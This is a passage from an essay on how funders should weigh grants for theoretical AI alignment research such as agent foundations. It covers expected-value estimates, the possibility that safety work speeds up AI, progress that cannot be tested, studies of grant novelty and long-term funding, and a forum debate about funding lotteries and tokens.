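| $2M | 10% | $500M | 0.005 | 0.0012 |
| $20M | 100% | $100M | 0.005 | 0.006 |

The second row is a fair way to use Dewey's 10%, since he was estimating how useful HRAD would be if it had already matured. One could get the one in ten chance from current forecasts by assuming a 50% chance that extremely capable AI arrives before 2028, too early for the theory to be ready, and a 20% chance that the theory is ready in time if it doesn't. Raising that 20% to 25% would put theory ahead again. Nobody can estimate this chance to within five percentage points, so the calculation can't settle the matter on its own.

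The argument from neglect also depends on what counts as theory. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave a total of $1.67 million to the six theorists it supported in and around agent foundations, which is close to the $2 million in the example. Someone who counts Resolution's grant as money for the same field should use a far higher figure. The argument then mostly disappears, though it remains strong for research that Resolution doesn't fund.

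The assumption of equal stakes is also doubtful, because safety research can speed up AI. Wei Dai gave this as a reason for giving up decision theory, according to Rice and Manheim. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* explains that MIRI tried to reduce the danger by choosing tools that would be useful for aligned systems in particular. Practical research may have done more harm than theory. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), Ngo argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI over the last decade and helped the three leading companies pursue it in the name of safety. If side effects cancelled half the benefit of experimental research in the example, its score would fall to 0.003, and theory would score higher even with a one in ten chance of maturing in time.

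In the discussion of Ngo's retrospective, one participant praised MIRI for having a plan that "failed gracefully", because it began with an attempt to understand agency and did little damage when that went slowly. Dai thought this was too generous, because MIRI had once planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team, and he saw no clear sign that it had dropped the idea by 2016. Theory that fails is probably fairly harmless, but it is harder to be sure about theory that succeeds, since a deep understanding of how minds work could also help people build more powerful ones.

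### Progress that nobody can recognise

A funder should eventually stop paying for research that won't produce anything valuable, but may be unable to tell which research that is. Suppose a theory has a 10% chance of being valuable. If it is valuable, there is a 30% chance that somebody will find a practical use for it within ten years, and if it isn't, nobody ever will. After ten years without a use, its chance of being valuable has fallen only to about 7%. The funder has learned little and could reasonably renew the grant, and do so again ten years later.

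One forum critic suspects theorists of using words like "pre-paradigmatic" and "deconfusion" to protect alignment theory from any test. The critic also complains that many of the theory's standard ideas make no testable predictions until AI has already begun a very rapid rise in capability. Theorists can reply that some things can't be tested in advance. That may be true, but it doesn't help a funder tell a good untestable theory from a bad one.

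A better answer is for theorists to state a problem in advance and then solve it. MIRI did this with logical uncertainty, which it described in its 2014 agenda and tackled two years later with logical induction. Any reader of the agenda could see that this was progress on one of its topics, but nobody could tell whether it was progress towards a safer AI. Funders could ask theorists to commit to problems in advance, while accepting that solving them would not show that the work makes AI safer.

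The gap may be permanent if the axioms never describe trained networks. Researchers had told Dewey that connecting the leading AI systems of 2017 to a complete set of axioms would be extremely difficult, and that people had learned less from trying to do so than from other theory or experiments. The paper on cooperation between programs credits its main result to an early contributor to agent foundations who has since become sceptical. In a comment on Ngo's retrospective, this person saw little connection between the field and the AIs that companies are developing now. They called agent foundations "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy", which they love doing, and left it to others to decide whether it deserves money or prestige.

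This is unusually good evidence, because the contributor understands the theory and gains nothing by playing it down. But it concerns present systems, and MIRI always said it was preparing for stronger ones. It also counts much less against theories that start from neural networks, such as those UK AISI asked for in 2025.

Funders could try to improve their own judgment by learning from experts. One forum user thinks Coefficient Giving could fund more work on the hard parts of alignment if more of its grantmakers understood those parts. But most of the grantmakers' conversations with experts are about money for the experts' own projects, so it is difficult for either side to speak freely.

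### The cost in people

Talented safety researchers are scarce, and those who work on theory could be doing other safety work. If a brilliant mathematician spends ten years on a theory that never proves useful, the field loses that other work, which may have been worth much more than the mathematician's salary. This argument has grown stronger as funding has increased, because money is now easier to replace than researchers.

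The strength of the objection that theory takes people away from more useful work depends on what they would have done otherwise. In 2016 Open Philanthropy thought MIRI mostly wasn't drawing people away from better jobs, though it admitted that its idea of a better job rested mainly on an intuition that safety research works best alongside the most advanced AI. Some people who study agent foundations would make mediocre experimenters, or would have stayed in pure mathematics, as Daniel Murfet could have done before he helped found Resolution. Others might have helped a company build more powerful AI. The objection is strong mainly for people like Christiano, who are equally good at practical safety research.

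Grantmakers' time is scarce as well. By one estimate, between 30 and 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and together they will soon direct more than $1 billion a year. If there are 50 of them, each is responsible for about $20 million. A grantmaker who spends 100 hours understanding one theorist's $50,000 proposal has used about 5% of a working year on 0.25% of that budget. Evaluating individual theorists carefully is therefore hard to justify unless some of them could turn out to be extraordinarily valuable.

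### What two studies of science funding found

Theorists often suspect that reviewers mark them down for being original. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this in a real grant competition at a leading research university. They assigned proposals to evaluators at random, so that evaluators could not choose ideas they already liked. Across 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs, evaluators gave systematically lower scores to highly novel proposals.

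Reviewers do seem to penalise novelty, as theorists complain, but the lower scores are a mistake only if novel projects turn out better than those scores imply. If original ideas fail more often, a careful reviewer should mark them down.

Boudreau and colleagues also found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. This suggests that people can be especially critical of work they know well, which is some reason to doubt that insiders will be too kind to agent foundations. But the researchers assigned the proposals, whereas evaluators on Lightcone Commons can choose whom to read and may know the applicants personally. The 2016 review of MIRI also does not fit this finding well, because the one outside reviewer with the right background for the HOL paper was the most impressed.

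*Incentives and Creativity* (Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, 2011) compared what scientists do with different kinds of grants. It followed 73 biomedical researchers appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds people instead of projects, commits to five years at a time, and is lenient if early work fails. The comparison group was several hundred similarly accomplished scientists who depended on grants from the US National Institutes of Health, which had shorter review cycles and expected the results applicants had set out in advance.

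The comparison suggested that the Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also produced more flops, as one would expect of people who take more risks. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso could not assign the appointments at random, so they adjusted for the scientists' earlier records. The institute may still have chosen scientists for promise that those records didn't show.

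This result is a good argument for giving established theorists several years of secure funding. It is a weaker argument for funding unknown ones, because the institute chose people who had already done excellent work. Biologists also run experiments, so they find out fairly soon when an idea is wrong and can use their freedom to try something better. A theorist with five years of funding and no such feedback might spend all five on the same mistake. Citations are also a poor guide in a field as small as agent foundations, since a theorist can collect them from a few colleagues without influencing anyone who builds AI.

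### A lower bar or a different one

Given this uncertainty, funders could spend less effort on choosing. Krakovna mentioned the idea of a lottery among proposals that pass a basic quality check. It would save grantmakers time and give novel proposals the same chance as familiar ones, and it would lose little if the reviewers couldn't rank the passing proposals anyway. But it would discard whatever the reviewers did know. Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, advises new grantmakers that most value comes from finding or creating projects many times better than their minimum standard, and that sorting projects near the standard matters much less. A sensible compromise would be to fund the few theorists whom good judges find exceptional and draw lots among the rest.

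One participant in a forum debate made a more radical proposal, advising grantmakers to give money to talented young safety researchers who couldn't prove their worth to a funder, and "don't ask questions". They thought there were thousands of such people with decent ideas, and that big nonprofits would make them far less productive.

A researcher who had benefited from early-career grants disagreed, and compared choosing what to fund to playing several slot machines with unknown payouts. In the researcher's view, grantmakers had already tried this kind of funding many times, mostly by paying people to learn new skills or change careers, and had not yet seen any research that changed the field. This was only weak evidence against the funding, since everyone knew success was unlikely, but it was a reason to set a higher standard and try other approaches. The researcher also thought the money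 was now attracting more insincere people.

A third participant replied that funders had hardly tried the right approach. This person agreed that the bar should be high but wanted different criteria. They argued that funders should value a good criticism as much as a new proposal, because in a large and confusing subject it is useful to know where not to look. They also wanted funders to judge applicants by how their thinking develops during at least a year of occasional mentoring, and then support them for two years or more without expecting much output. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker in the same discussion said that most of the organization's career-transition grants lasted less than a year, and that it did not normally expect to renew them.

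Experienced alignment researchers would choose whom to fund. Each might receive five tokens, each enough to pay for one person for two years. With 20 researchers and a cost of $80,000 per person per year, the scheme would cost $16 million, about a tenth of the grant to Resolution. It would suit theorists much better than a call for 300-word proposals, because the judges would have seen how they think. An unknown person would still have to find one of the 20, and the 20 would probably choose people who share their views.

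The second and third participants also disagreed about what newcomers should study. The researcher with the slot machines had wasted a lot of time looking for original ideas before understanding what made alignment hard, and wanted others to start by building on past agent foundations research. The advocate of tokens thought that most of that research was unnecessary detail, that most people who study it miss its deeper lessons, and that it was more important to keep asking why a question mattered and what anyone could do with the answer. The researcher was persuaded that experienced judges would look for this. But the advocate thought alignment was so hard that even a well-designed programme would be mostly a waste, and wanted the money spent on delaying advanced AI and making people smarter instead.
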